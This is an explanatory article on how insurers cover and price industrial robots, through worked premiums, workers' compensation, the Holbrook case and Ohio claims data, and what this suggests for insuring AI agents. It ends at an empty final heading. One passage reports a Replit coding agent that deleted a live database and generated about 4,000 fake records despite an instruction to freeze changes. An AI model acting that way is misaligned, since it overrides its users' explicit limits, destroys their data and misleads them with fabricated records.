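# What industrial robot insurance suggests about insuring autonomous AI agents

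## How does insurance work, and what is being insured?

Industrial robot insurance pays for the injuries, damage and lost production that programmable machines cause in factories and warehouses. Insurers have covered these machines for decades, mostly through ordinary workplace, property and liability policies. AI agents are newer to insurers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, then plans steps and acts through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to place orders, move funds and change software. Insurers must decide whether to cover the losses when an agent goes wrong, at what price and on what conditions, a decision called underwriting.

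### A premium, worked through

A policyholder pays the insurer a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer pays for certain losses if they happen. Take 1,000 similar firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an accident that costs $200,000 (the figures are invented). The expected loss of each firm is the chance multiplied by the size:

0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year.

The average loss is $2,000 per firm each year, but any one firm loses either nothing or $200,000, which could close a small business. Across all 1,000 firms, about ten accidents a year cost about $2 million in total. If an accident at one firm doesn't change the chance of an accident at another, the count falls between seven and 13 in roughly three years out of four. The insurer can therefore plan for the total, even though no single firm can plan for its own loss.

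The premium must exceed the expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is $2,000 per firm, and the insurer adds $600 for staff, brokers and claims handling (the expense loading) and $300 for the risk of a year with unusually high claims (the risk loading). Each firm then pays $2,900. In an average year, claims will take about 69% of premiums, a share that insurers call the loss ratio.

After expenses the insurer has $2.3 million for claims, enough for 11 accidents. Twelve or more will happen in about three years out of ten, so the insurer needs capital of its own. Regulators typically set the minimum by the loss expected in the worst year out of 200, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. In the example, such a year brings 19 accidents and $3.8 million in claims, which leaves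 $1.5 million for capital to cover. The insurer can reduce that amount by buying reinsurance, which is insurance against its own largest losses. A reinsurer might agree, for a fee, to pay for every accident after the fifteenth.

Most policies have a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. With a deductible of $20,000, the insurer pays $180,000 per accident, expected claims fall to $1,800 per firm, and the premium falls to $2,700 if the loadings stay the same. The firm saves $200 in premium and takes on $200 of expected loss, so on average it gains nothing. In practice, the deductible keeps out small claims that cost more to handle than they are worth and leaves the firm some reason to avoid accidents.

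A limit caps what the insurer will pay, so a firm with a $1 million limit must pay the remaining $2 million of a $3 million judgment itself. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from coverage. With affirmative coverage, the policy names a risk and the insurer agrees to pay for losses from it. Coverage is silent when the policy neither names the risk nor excludes it, and the insurer may then owe money for a risk it probably never priced.

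Firms differ in size, so insurers charge per unit of an exposure base, such as payroll, property value or revenue. Many then raise or lower the premium based on the firm's loss history (its record of past claims), an adjustment called experience rating.

### Which risks insurers can take on

The sum above works only for some risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses Berliner's classic 1982 list into six conditions for insurability. Losses must happen by chance; the insurer must be able to assess their likelihood and size; they must be largely independent of one another; the largest possible loss must have a ceiling; the premium must suit both sides; and the policyholder must not cause losses on purpose or grow careless about them. Trout and colleagues treat insurability as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much risk a given insurer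 wants.

The maximum possible loss matters more than the expected loss suggests. If each of the 1,000 firms instead had a 0.01% chance of a $20 million loss, the expected loss per firm would still be $2,000. At the same $2,900 premium, the insurer would pay nothing in most years, but about once a decade it would face a claim nearly nine times as large as the money it has for claims that year. It would need far more capital, which costs money, so the premium would rise.

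Losses stop being independent when one cause affects many policyholders at once. Insurers call these correlated losses, and insuring more firms no longer makes the total more predictable. A broken gripper in one plant does not break the gripper in the next, but a flaw in an AI model could affect many of the agents that use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents it examined relied on just three families of AI model.

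An insurer also has to establish what happened. When a robot crushes a worker's hand, the injury has a known time and place, and a medical bill shows the cost of treatment. With AI agents, Trout and colleagues warn, it is often impossible to tell without proper technical logs whether a loss came from an error in the underlying model or from the way a business configured it.

They cite a Geneva Association report in which over 90% of business leaders wanted cover tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that an extra 10% would cover the claims. That depends on the expected loss, which nobody has yet measured well.

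### Two reasons to inspect

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss. In the example of the 1,000 firms, a safeguard that costs $500 a year and halves the chance of an accident would cut a firm's expected annual loss by $1,000, so an uninsured firm should buy it. A firm with full cover at a fixed premium would gain nothing from it. Even with the $20,000 deductible, the firm would save only $100 a year on average, far less than the safeguard costs.

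The insurer, however, would save $900 a year in expected claims. If it can confirm that the safeguard is in place, it can offer $450 off the premium. The firm comes out $50 ahead, and the insurer has $450 left to pay for the inspection and keep as profit. Without the inspection, the arrangement wouldn't work, because any firm could claim the discount. Insurers use inspections, advice, required safeguards and monitoring to prevent losses, and they call this work loss control.

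With AI agents, the problem can arise in more than one firm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of how to price and insure agents, describes how full cover reduces a provider's investment in safety and how insured users deploy agents where more is at stake. Its remedies include coinsurance, under which the policyholder pays a share of every loss, and contracts that tie cover to disclosure and monitoring. People outside the contract may also respond to insurance. Trout and colleagues cite scholars who find that ransomware insurance made ransomware more profitable for criminals.

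Adverse selection arises earlier, when firms decide whether to buy insurance. Suppose half of the 1,000 firms are careful, with a 0.5% chance of an accident, and half are careless, with a 1.5% chance. The average is still 1%, and an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $2,900 for full cover. Careful firms, whose expected loss is only $1,000, may decide not to buy it. If they all leave, the remaining 500 firms cost the insurer an average of $3,000 each in claims, more than they pay, and the premium has to rise to $3,900.

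Experience rating does little here to distinguish careful firms from careless ones, because accidents are rare. After ten years, about 95% of the careful firms will have had no accident, but so will about 86% of the careless ones. An insurer learns much more from looking at how a firm works than from its clean record.

Insurers would find it hard to see the differences between agents from outside. Trout and colleagues imagine two voice agents that give customers financial advice, only one of which has robust output filters and proper human oversight. The two look alike on an application form. Public documents would not help much, because Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. An insurer would have to ask for this information or run its own tests.

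### A robot cell and an AI agent

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves parts, tools or goods in a factory or warehouse. The international standard, which the International Federation of Robotics uses in *industrial robots*, defines it more narrowly as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", in other words an arm. The Federation reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that about 5 million were at work in 2025 and that factories installed more than 600,000 that year.

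Most robot arms work in a cell. According to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, a fence, an interlocked gate or a light curtain separates workers from the arm while it runs automatically. In most circumstances, the robot stops if someone enters. To program it, a trained worker steps inside with a handheld control called a teach pendant. The arm may then move no faster than 250 millimetres a second, and only while the worker holds a switch in its middle position.

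A cobot, or collaborative robot, works alongside people and needs no fence. Light materials, rounded edges, padding and force sensors limit the harm if it touches someone. The name can be misleading, because an arm with these features may still hold a sharp tool. For this reason, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US robot safety standard of October 2025 uses the term "collaborative application" and covers the whole task, including the tool and the workpiece.

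AI agents have no agreed definition of this kind. Staufer and colleagues looked for four properties: the system works with little oversight, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into steps, changes things through its tools as well as conversing, and handles new and loosely specified tasks. Their practical test for the second property was at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions.

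| | Industrial robot cell | Deployed AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One spot in one plant | Any system its accounts and tools reach |
| Range of actions | Programmed motions within a known space | Whatever its tools permit, in an order nobody wrote down beforehand |
| Source of harm | Energy: electricity, air pressure, hydraulics, moving weight | Access: permissions, passwords, data, money |
| Who can change it | Programmers, integrators and maintenance staff | The deployer, the developer and the model provider, plus outsiders through text the agent reads |
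| Pace of change | Steady until someone reprograms or retools it | New models, tools or instructions can arrive within a policy year |
| Who can be harmed | Mainly workers within reach of the arm | The business itself, its customers, its partners and strangers |

A robot arm injures people who are within its reach, whereas an AI agent can do damage with no one nearby. In a case that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents happen during programming, testing or maintenance, when people are inside the arm's reach. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database and generated about 4,000 fake records, despite instructions to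 freeze all changes.

Change is also easier to detect in a robot cell than in an AI agent. An inspector can tell whether anyone has altered the robot's safety settings since the last visit by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from those settings. An insurer could also record an agent's permissions and instructions, but that record would not show how a new model behaves under them. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that the length of task coding agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, which would mean eightfold growth during a one-year policy.

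The contrast between robots and AI agents is not always sharp. Some robots now adjust their own programs in response to sensor readings, and the 2025 standard includes cyber threats among the safety risks of a robot cell. An agent that can only read one folder and draft replies for a person to send is more restricted than many robots.

### Three firms behind one agent

The robot standard has separate parts for the maker of the robot, the integrator who builds it into a cell, and the employer who uses it. AI agents involve a similar chain of companies. A model provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind trains the general-purpose model. A developer such as Harvey or ElevenLabs builds an agent on top of it. A deployer, such as a bank, hospital group or law firm, uses the agent. One company can hold more than one of these roles. Anthropic, for example, makes both the Claude models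 and the agent Claude Code.

Each firm that builds or deploys an AI agent needs its own cover for damage to its systems and for claims from others, and each controls different precautions. A deployer can restrict what an agent can access but usually cannot fix the underlying model. A discount on the deployer's premium may therefore not reward the firm best able to prevent the loss. Robots can also involve many firms. *Taking control* (Lloyd's, 2019) lists installers, integrators, consultants, maintenance teams and possibly cloud providers for a single collaborative robot, in addition to its designer and manufacturer.

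Lloyd's also encountered the data shortage that insurers now face with AI agents. One of its interviewees said, "There are simply not enough cobots in the market to get accident statistics". Insurers nevertheless covered robots, and attached inspections and engineering standards to the cover. They might do the same for AI agents, and so become private overseers of how businesses use them, but the lack of loss data may prevent this.

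## Which policies pay when an industrial robot causes harm?

A single robot accident can lead to claims under half a dozen ordinary policies held by different companies. Two specialists at the reinsurer Swiss Re concluded in *The Robots Are Here* (Mandigo and Weireter, 2018) that robots raise new questions for nearly every line of business insurance.

In a hypothetical accident at a car-parts factory, a robot arm stops on a fault, and one of the factory's technicians enters the cell to clear it. The arm restarts, crushes the technician's shoulder and drives its own wrist into a steel fixture, which strips the gears and burns out a motor. The line stands idle for ten days. Mandigo and Weireter describe a similar real accident at an Alabama auto-parts plant, where a worker entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted and fatally crushed her.

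The invented accident causes four main losses:

| Loss | Amount | Policy that usually pays | Who holds the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician's treatment and lost wages | $250,000 | Workers' compensation | The factory |
| Further damages that the technician claims in court | $1.5 million | General and product liability | The integrator and the robot maker |
| Repair of the arm | $90,000 | Equipment breakdown | The factory |
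| Income lost while the line is down | $400,000 | Business income cover | The factory |

Two more policies matter if the cause lies in software. Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers a supplier whose product fails and costs a customer money. Cyber insurance covers losses from attacks on computer systems.

### The technician's injury

Workers' compensation pays the technician's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. Under Part One of the standard US policy, the insurer pays whatever benefits state law requires, with no dollar limit, according to the insurance reference site InsuranceXDate. If the law adds a penalty because the employer broke safety rules or committed serious and wilful misconduct, the employer must pay the extra amount itself.

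The same policies pay whether or not a robot caused the injury. A 2015 article in the trade publication Carrier Management quotes a law firm's report that puts robot injuries in the same category as injuries from a hammer, a wrench or a computer keyboard.

Under the exclusive remedy rule, the technician usually gives up the right to sue the employer in exchange for these benefits. State law sets the benefits, which generally don't cover pain and suffering, so a badly injured worker has good reason to sue someone else. The rule doesn't protect the integrator that programmed the cell or the company that made the arm.

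An integrator that is sued may still demand that the factory share the damages, for example because the factory trained the technician badly. Insurers call this a third-party-over action, and Part Two of the policy, employers' liability, covers it. Part Two also covers some claims by the technician's family. The National Council on Compensation Insurance's *Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance Policy* (1991), an earlier edition of the standard form, limits Part Two to injuries arising "out of and in the course of" the employee's work.

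### The death of Wanda Holbrook

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician at the Ventra Ionia plant in Michigan, died on July 7, 2015, when a robot crushed her head. Trade accounts of the case are unreliable. IMA's *Emerging Liability Exposures in Advanced Manufacturing*, a 2026 guide from an insurance broker, describes what appears to be the same death, but reports that the robot was a collaborative one and that the victim's wife sued the five companies that made it. According to the court records, Holbrook was killed in a walled line of conventional industrial robots, and her husband sued six defendants, not all of them robot makers.

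The most detailed account comes from *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021). The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. To enter a zone, a worker had to press a button outside its door. This stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls to keep out robots from adjacent zones. A green light then showed the zone was safe to enter, and the worker had to lock the door open.

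Both sides agreed on the most likely course of events. A robot from zone 150 had reached into zone 140 for a trailer hitch, failed to lift it and come to rest across the lowered wall. Holbrook should have left and entered zone 140 through its own door, but she climbed over the wall, so zone 140 stayed live and the wall on its far side stayed down. After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors in zone 140 apparently registered the fixture as empty, and a robot from zone 130 came in with a new hitch and struck her. A four-millimetre shift in the part was enough to cause that reading. Within hours, the line was reprogrammed to shut down completely whenever anyone opened a door.

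Her employer paid workers' compensation until April 2016. It then argued that she was acting outside the scope of her job, and later settled for $125,000, according to a November 2020 U.S. District Court opinion. Michigan law makes workers' compensation the "exclusive remedy" against an employer, and in March 2017 her husband sued six other companies.

Those companies fared very differently:

- One robot maker won dismissal in August 2019 because none of its machines was involved, according to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of rulings in the case. In Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019), the law firm counts this as an early exit that probably spared the company high legal costs. It still took more than two years.
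- FANUC, which supplied the robots, left the case by agreement in June 2021.
- Flex-N-Gate, the employer's affiliate, had ordered the line. It won dismissal in September 2021, partly because both sides agreed that it had neither made nor sold the product.
- Prodomax, the integrator, had designed, built and installed the line. The product liability claims against it survived the same ruling.

Prodomax had argued that Holbrook misused the line in a way the company could not have foreseen. The judge disagreed, because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were meant to stop people from crossing between zones. The lowered wall stood only 37 inches above a platform at the spot where she climbed.

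The judge also ruled that the program controlling the robots was a product. The husband's separate negligence claim therefore failed, and Michigan's cap on product liability damages applied, though an exception for gross negligence could still lift it. Classifying the program as a product affects how large a claim the integrator's insurer could face. Another law firm's note, Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022), called the ruling a possible outlier because courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product.

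Contracts can shift the cost again, so two companies with sensible policies may still not know which of them will pay for a lawsuit. Flex-N-Gate wanted Prodomax to pay its legal bills under an indemnity clause in Flex-N-Gate's standard terms for the $3.48 million order. Prodomax had quoted with its own standard terms, which had no such clause. In October 2021, the U.S. District Court left a jury to decide whether the quotation was a binding offer, which would determine whose terms applied.

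### Claims against the integrator and the robot maker

In the invented accident, the technician claims $1.5 million from the integrator and the robot maker. Their general liability policies, which usually include product liability, pay when someone outside the company suffers bodily injury or property damage. The insurer normally pays for lawyers as well as damages, so the policy would help even a company like the robot maker whose machines had nothing to do with Holbrook's death.

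The factory has general liability insurance too, but its policy won't pay the technician. The standard US form excludes injury to the policyholder's own employees, because workers' compensation covers them. If the arm had hit a visiting delivery driver, the factory's general liability insurer would have had to handle the claim.

Now suppose the integrator's software freezes the arm without hurting anyone or breaking anything, and the factory loses ten days of production. Its $400,000 loss is purely financial, and general liability insurance typically doesn't cover that. The factory could claim against the integrator, whose tech E&O policy would apply. In *Robotics exposures reboot risk*, a 2019 Business Insurance report, Morgan Kyte of the broker Marsh named E&O, general liability and cyber as the essential policies for a robot maker.

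### The damaged arm

The factory's property policy may pay for damage to the arm, depending on the cause. The standard wording, reproduced in PropertyCasualty360's *Building and Personal Property Coverage Form* (2018), covers "direct physical loss of or damage to" insured property. A separate form determines which causes are covered. Even the broadest version, Insurance Services Office's *Causes of Loss* (2011), excludes mechanical breakdown, damage from electrical current, wear and tear, hidden defects, and faulty design, workmanship and maintenance. If one of these faults starts a fire, however, the insurer pays for the fire damage.

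Equipment breakdown insurance fills much of this gap. The standard form appears in Liberty Mutual's *Equipment Breakdown Policy Inventory*, a policy for the State of West Virginia that ran from July 2019 to July 2020. It defines a "breakdown" as a mechanical, electrical or pressure failure that physically damages the equipment and makes repair or replacement necessary. The stripped gears and the burnt-out motor appear to qualify. Wear alone does not, but the insurer will pay if wear leads to a breakdown. According to the Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Boiler Machinery FAQ* (2022), this insurance also covers damage from operator error, which causes more than 35% of equipment breakdowns.

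Many robot problems do not count as breakdowns under the form. It excludes malfunctions such as poor alignment or calibration, so an arm that drifts and misplaces welds for a week has not broken down. It also excludes the functioning of a safety device, so if a light curtain stops the arm because someone has walked in, the factory bears the cost of the pause.

Mutual Boiler Re's *Reliable Robotics Take on Tasks* (2019) puts the price of an industrial robot at $25,000 to $400,000. A fire could cost far more, and a research director at the insurer FM Global told Business Insurance that a spreading robot fire was among the worst cases. The breakdown form excludes fire, even when a breakdown starts it, so the property insurer pays for that loss.

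When separate insurers cover breakdown and collision damage, disputes are likely, and the breakdown form has a procedure for them. Suppose the breakdown insurer accepts $30,000 of the $90,000 repair, for the motor. It argues that the gears are collision damage and that the property insurer should pay for them, but the property insurer denies owing anything. Each insurer then pays half of the disputed $60,000, so the factory receives $60,000 from the breakdown insurer and $30,000 from the property insurer. Arbitrators later decide who was right, and an insurer that paid too little must repay the other with interest. The procedure works only if both policies contain a matching clause and everyone agrees on the total loss.

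Once the breakdown insurer has paid, it takes over the factory's right to recover the money from whoever caused the damage. It could sue the integrator for bad programming, and the integrator's liability insurer might end up paying for the repair. The factory can give up this right in writing before any loss occurs, and an integrator may ask it to do so in their contract.

The form also gives the insurer some control over the machine before anything goes wrong. Any of the insurer's representatives can immediately suspend breakdown cover for equipment in a dangerous condition by giving written notice.

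### The stopped line

Lost income is the largest of the factory's own losses in the example, and the easiest to leave uninsured. The standard business income form, which a policyholder quotes in a court filing, the *Rococo Steak Complaint*, covers income lost through the "necessary 'suspension'" of operations, but only if the property policy covers the cause of the suspension. The property policy does not cover mechanical breakdown, so the factory needs business income cover that does.

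Under the standard breakdown form, business income cover pays the net profit the factory would have earned, plus continuing costs such as payroll, but only if the factory has bought it. West Virginia's policy, which cost $275,000 a year, did not include it. The policy covered boilers, pressure vessels, generators and large air conditioners, with a $5 million limit per breakdown and a $1 million deductible. On the same terms, the factory would collect nothing for the arm, because $90,000 is below the deductible, and nothing for its ten idle days.

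A factory with the cover must work to reduce the loss, for example by restarting part of the line, running overtime or using surplus machines. If a customer cancels a contract because of the stoppage, the insurer doesn't pay for business lost after the factory could have resumed work. The form also excludes any increase in the loss caused by a law or ruling that restricts the equipment's use. This exclusion could matter a great deal after a serious injury, because a safety regulator might keep the line shut after the arm is ready to run.

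### A machinery loss or a cyber loss?

Suppose the arm restarted because of a faulty software update. The standard breakdown form's definition of a breakdown excludes "defects, erasures, errors, limitations or viruses" in computer equipment and programs. The factory could argue that it is claiming for stripped gears, which are a mechanical failure whatever caused them. The insurer could point out that the form restores cover when wear and tear leads to a breakdown but has no similar provision for software.

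Fremont Insurance Company's *Equipment Breakdown Coverage* (2021) contains almost the same software exclusion, but adds a sentence that requires the insurer to pay if a breakdown follows. That sentence largely settles the argument in the factory's favour, and could decide who pays for the arm.

Neither form pays if the update only freezes the arm, because there is no physical damage. Mattisson (2025) asks in *Rethinking Engineering Insurance in the Age of AI*, an article from a South African underwriting firm, whether an AI system's failure after a remote update is a cyber event, an electronic equipment loss or neither. Mattisson writes that most engineering policies exclude cyber risks and were not designed for automation. The same problem arises with the coding agent that deleted a live database, because it destroyed records but left the hardware intact.

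A cyberattack can also leave damage uninsured. Cyber policies commonly pay for restoring data and for income lost during an attack, but exclude injuries and damage to machinery. If the factory's breakdown policy excludes cyber events, the factory may be unable to claim on either policy for a robot arm wrecked by a hacker. Some insurers avoid this problem by covering both risks in one policy. FM Global told Business Insurance in 2019 that its all-risk property policy would cover a cyberattack on a robot that damaged essential equipment and interrupted the business.

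### Insurance sold specifically for robots

Since 2016, the insurer AIG has offered specialised cover to companies that make or operate robots. Business Insurance reported in 2019 that the package included robotics errors and omissions (E&O) cover and general and product liability cover, on separate policies, along with risk management services. AIG could provide up to $75 million of E&O cover, though it typically provided no more than $10 million in any one layer. Layers divide a large limit among insurers. A company that wants $30 million of cover might buy three layers of $10 million, and the second insurer pays only when a loss has used up the first layer.

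Most of the E&O buyers were software and technology developers that were already AIG customers and were moving into AI. The factory in the example would therefore have been an unusual buyer and would probably have relied on the ordinary policies above. Kyte thought one combined product would leave robot makers with no gaps between policies, but said few insurers sold policies that fitted together well.

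IMA reports that by 2026 insurers offered specialised programs for companies that make, use or program cobots, and that the market for AI and automation cover was growing quickly. It still goes through the risks one policy at a time. It advises manufacturers to check where general liability, cyber and workers' compensation policies might stop paying, then consider separate tech E&O cover or an AI endorsement (an amendment to an existing policy). General liability insurers can now add endorsements that exclude losses from generative AI.

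A specialised policy has to define what a robot is. Mandigo and Weireter found no single definition that would work, and asked whether a drone, an autonomous car or a complex industrial machine would count. The equipment breakdown form doesn't need such a definition, because it applies to electrical and mechanical equipment in general.

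## How do insurers price the risk of industrial robots?

Insurers mostly price a factory's robots as part of the business that owns them, using its payroll, the value of its property and its past claims rather than a table of robot losses. A robot affects the premium when it changes one of those three factors. US workers' compensation is the clearest example because its rates and formula are public.

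### From payroll to premium

In most US states, rates start with the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which collects data and recommends rates to insurers and regulators, according to NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*. NCCI groups employers into classes by line of business. Nearly everyone on a factory floor belongs to the factory's class, whether they weld by hand or program the robot that welds. Office staff have a separate and much cheaper class. Each class's rate, charged per $100 of payroll, reflects the claims of all its employers.

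NCCI's table for Alaska, *Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Alaska* (2026), lists more than 500 class codes, with payroll rates from about four cents to just over $30. These rates apply to assigned-risk policies, which are for employers that can't find cover in the ordinary market. Suppose the car-parts factory from the earlier accident has such a policy and a payroll of $7.5 million, and its production workers fall into the class for machine shops:

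| Employees | Annual payroll | Rate per $100 | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | $6,000,000 | $1.585 | $95,100 |
| Office | $1,500,000 | $0.200 | $3,000 |
| Total | $7,500,000 | | $98,100 |

This calculation does not include the number of robots. If the factory were classified as a car manufacturer, its production rate would be $2.456 and its total premium would be $150,360, which is 53% more for the same robots doing the same work.

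Robots still affect the premium by reducing payroll. If the factory replaces ten welders who earn $60,000 each, its payroll falls by $600,000 and its premium by $9,510 a year. That reduction is fair if the injuries disappear along with the jobs. If the robots also make the remaining work more dangerous, the premium will be too low until the claims come in. The class rate also adjusts slowly, because it pools injuries from robot cells with injuries from lathes, forklifts and ladders across all machine shops.

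### How past claims change the price

For all but the smallest employers, the insurer then multiplies the premium by an experience modification, or "mod", which is the usual form of experience rating in workers' compensation. An employer with a mod of 0.80 pays 20% less than the class rate, and one with 1.20 pays 20% more. The mod is usually based on claims from three policy years, the last of which ends a year before the new policy starts.

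The formula divides each claim at a dollar amount called the split point. The part below it is the primary loss and the part above is the excess loss. Primary losses have a much larger effect on the mod because actuaries consider them more predictive, as Claims Journal (2013) reported. The severity of an accident often depends on luck, such as whether a falling part bruises a foot or crushes it, but a factory with many accidents probably has a safety problem, even if each one cost little.

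NCCI's formula is:

Mod = (Aₚ + W × Aₑ + (1 − W) × Eₑ + B) ÷ (E + B)

- Aₚ and Aₑ are the employer's actual primary and excess losses.
- E is the total loss expected of an employer with this payroll in this class, and Eₑ is the excess part of it.
- W is a weight between 0 and 1. A low W means that the employer's own excess losses count for little and the class average counts for a lot.
- B, the ballast, is a stabilising amount that keeps the mod from swinging too far from 1.

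Pennsylvania has its own rating plan, but it also bases expected losses on payroll. PCRB's *Section VI Rating Procedure*, the state rating bureau's manual, multiplies each class's payroll by an expected loss factor.

Suppose the car-parts factory has expected losses of $120,000 over the three years, of which $72,000 is excess. Let W be 0.1, B $40,000 and the split point $20,000 (all invented). In a normal period, the factory has $30,000 of small injuries, all below the split point:

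(30,000 + 0 + 0.9 × 72,000 + 40,000) ÷ 160,000 = 0.84

Now add the technician's crushed shoulder, a $250,000 claim. If the state caps any single claim at $200,000 for this purpose, the accident adds $20,000 of primary loss and $180,000 of excess loss:

(50,000 + 0.1 × 180,000 + 0.9 × 72,000 + 40,000) ÷ 160,000 = 1.08

The accident raises the factory's annual premium from about $82,600 to about $105,900. The claim stays in the calculation for three years, so the factory pays about $70,000 extra, well under a third of what the insurer pays. Alaska's assigned-risk surcharge, 25% of the premium above $6,000, would raise the extra cost to about $87,000.

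Ten separate injuries of $20,000 each would have been far more expensive for the factory. They also total $200,000, but all of it is primary loss, so the mod would be 2.09. The cause of an injury doesn't affect the mod, so a shoulder crushed by a robot counts the same as one crushed by a forklift if the two claims cost the same.

The cap on single claims also limits how much one severe accident can affect the mod. *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, a document from the Oregon workers' compensation insurer SAIF, explains that very large claims are generally poor predictors of future losses. The revised method it describes sets the cap at the 95th percentile of lost-time claims, those by workers who missed more than a few days of work. This lowered the cap in every state.

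Even this formula, which draws on a huge supply of ordinary injury claims, became less accurate when its settings weren't updated. The split point was $5,000 for two decades. As claim costs rose, a growing share of each claim counted as excess, and the mod became worse at separating good employers from bad ones. NCCI raised the split point to $10,000 in 2013 and $13,500 in 2014. *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's Experience Rating Plan* (Evans, 2021) identifies the fixed split point as the main cause of the decline, although tests showed that the plan still worked well in general. Since 2024, the split point has varied by state, according to *NCCI Changes to 2024 Experience Mod Rating Data* (Karas and Bizer, 2024).

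### Buildings, machines and idle days

Property insurers first estimate what it would cost to rebuild the plant and replace its contents. They multiply this total by a rate that depends on the building's construction, its occupancy (what it is used for) and its protection, such as sprinklers, alarms and water supply. They also consider hazards next door. A plant that sprays solvent-based paint is a worse fire risk than one that drills cold metal, whether people or robots do the spraying.

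Suppose the car-parts factory has $40 million of buildings, machines and stock, including 40 robot arms worth $100,000 each. At an invented rate of 15 cents per $100, its property premium is $60,000, and the robots account for $6,000 of that. If poor sprinklers pushed the rate up to 25 cents, the premium would rise to $100,000, an increase of $40,000 that is much larger than the robots' share.

Insurers also base the price of equipment breakdown cover on insured values, then adjust it for the kinds of machinery, their condition and the deductible. If the policy includes lost income, the insurer must estimate how long a breakdown would stop production. The factory loses $40,000 for each idle day. The $90,000 repair in the earlier accident took ten days, but if a custom-built arm took 12 weeks to replace, the factory would lose $2.4 million over 60 working days. A robot's price is therefore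 a poor guide to the size of the claim. A plant with a spare arm, or a second line that can make the same part, is a better risk than one that depends on a single cell.

Jens Alkemper, a research director at the property insurer FM Global, recommended a similar approach in 2019, telling Business Insurance that companies should understand how much they depend on their robots and should inspect and maintain them like any other machinery. FM Global's records showed no particular spike in robot losses. That was reassuring about fires and breakdowns, but it doesn't give an insurer a loss rate per robot or much information about injuries, which are covered mainly by other insurers. Alkemper also warned that the risk was changing.

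### What a robot loss table would contain

The closest thing to a robot loss table is *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda et al., 2026). It uses records from the Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation, which insures about two-thirds of the state's workers. No field in those records marked a claim as robot-related, so the researchers searched the short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "manipulator" and "teach pendant", and found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers rated each description on a five-point scale, from definitely robot-related to definitely not, and discussed the uncertain cases. They confirmed 1,076 of the claims (45%) as robot-related.

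Those claims cost over $8.3 million, and 75.1% of them came from manufacturing. About 85% of all the claims were medical-only, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days, and these cost $816 on average. The other 159 were lost-time claims, which averaged $47,526 and made up 91% of the total cost.

An insurer would struggle to set a rate from these figures. Six workers who could never return to any job accounted for 49% of the cost. Without those six claims, the average cost per claim falls from $7,718 to about $3,960. The total, roughly $415,000 a year, is also small for a state system that covers more than 250,000 employers. An insurer that ignored robots and charged by class would see little difference in its overall results, although a few employers might pay too little.

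Deciding what counts as a robot loss is also hard. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims but only 41% of the cost. Much of the rest came from falls and strains, such as back injuries from loading parts for a robot. Five falls in construction accounted for about 15% of the total cost. An insurer that priced robots by the force of a moving arm would miss many of these injuries.

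The study classed 76% of the claims as involving robot arms in collaborative applications, but this is weak evidence that cobots cause most robot injuries. The category probably includes many conventional arms that people worked beside. Cobots made up only around 3% of installed robots in 2015, according to Lloyd's, and the claims go back to 2001. The claim descriptions were only one to three sentences long, and in 55% of cases the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage.

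The study's main limitation for pricing is that Suresh and colleagues could count claims but not calculate rates, because reliable employee numbers were missing for some employers. Annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and the study suggests that better safety standards may have helped. To tell whether each robot had become safer, an insurer would also need to know how many robots were running and for how many hours. The count is also too low, because most very large employers insure themselves, some workers never file a claim, and the keyword search may have missed cases. The study did not adjust costs for inflation, and its results may not hold in other states.

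National counts are smaller still, apart from deaths:

| What was counted | Period | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot accidents reported to OSHA | 1984–2017 | 38, including 27 that killed a worker | Lloyd's |
| Robot-related deaths in the federal census of fatal work injuries | 1992–2017 | 41 | Suresh and colleagues |
| Robot incidents in OSHA's severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 | Suresh and colleagues |

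The federal census includes more deaths than the OSHA records, even though it covers a shorter period, so the OSHA records must have missed some. Even the census figure is fewer than two deaths a year across the United States, which leaves an actuary with very few deaths to divide by type of robot, task or safeguard.

In 2019 there were still too few cobots for accident statistics, so Lloyd's recommended a dedicated risk assessment for each use, supported by data on how the machines performed in practice. An underwriter would therefore have to examine the particular workplace.

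### Did robots make workers' compensation cheaper?

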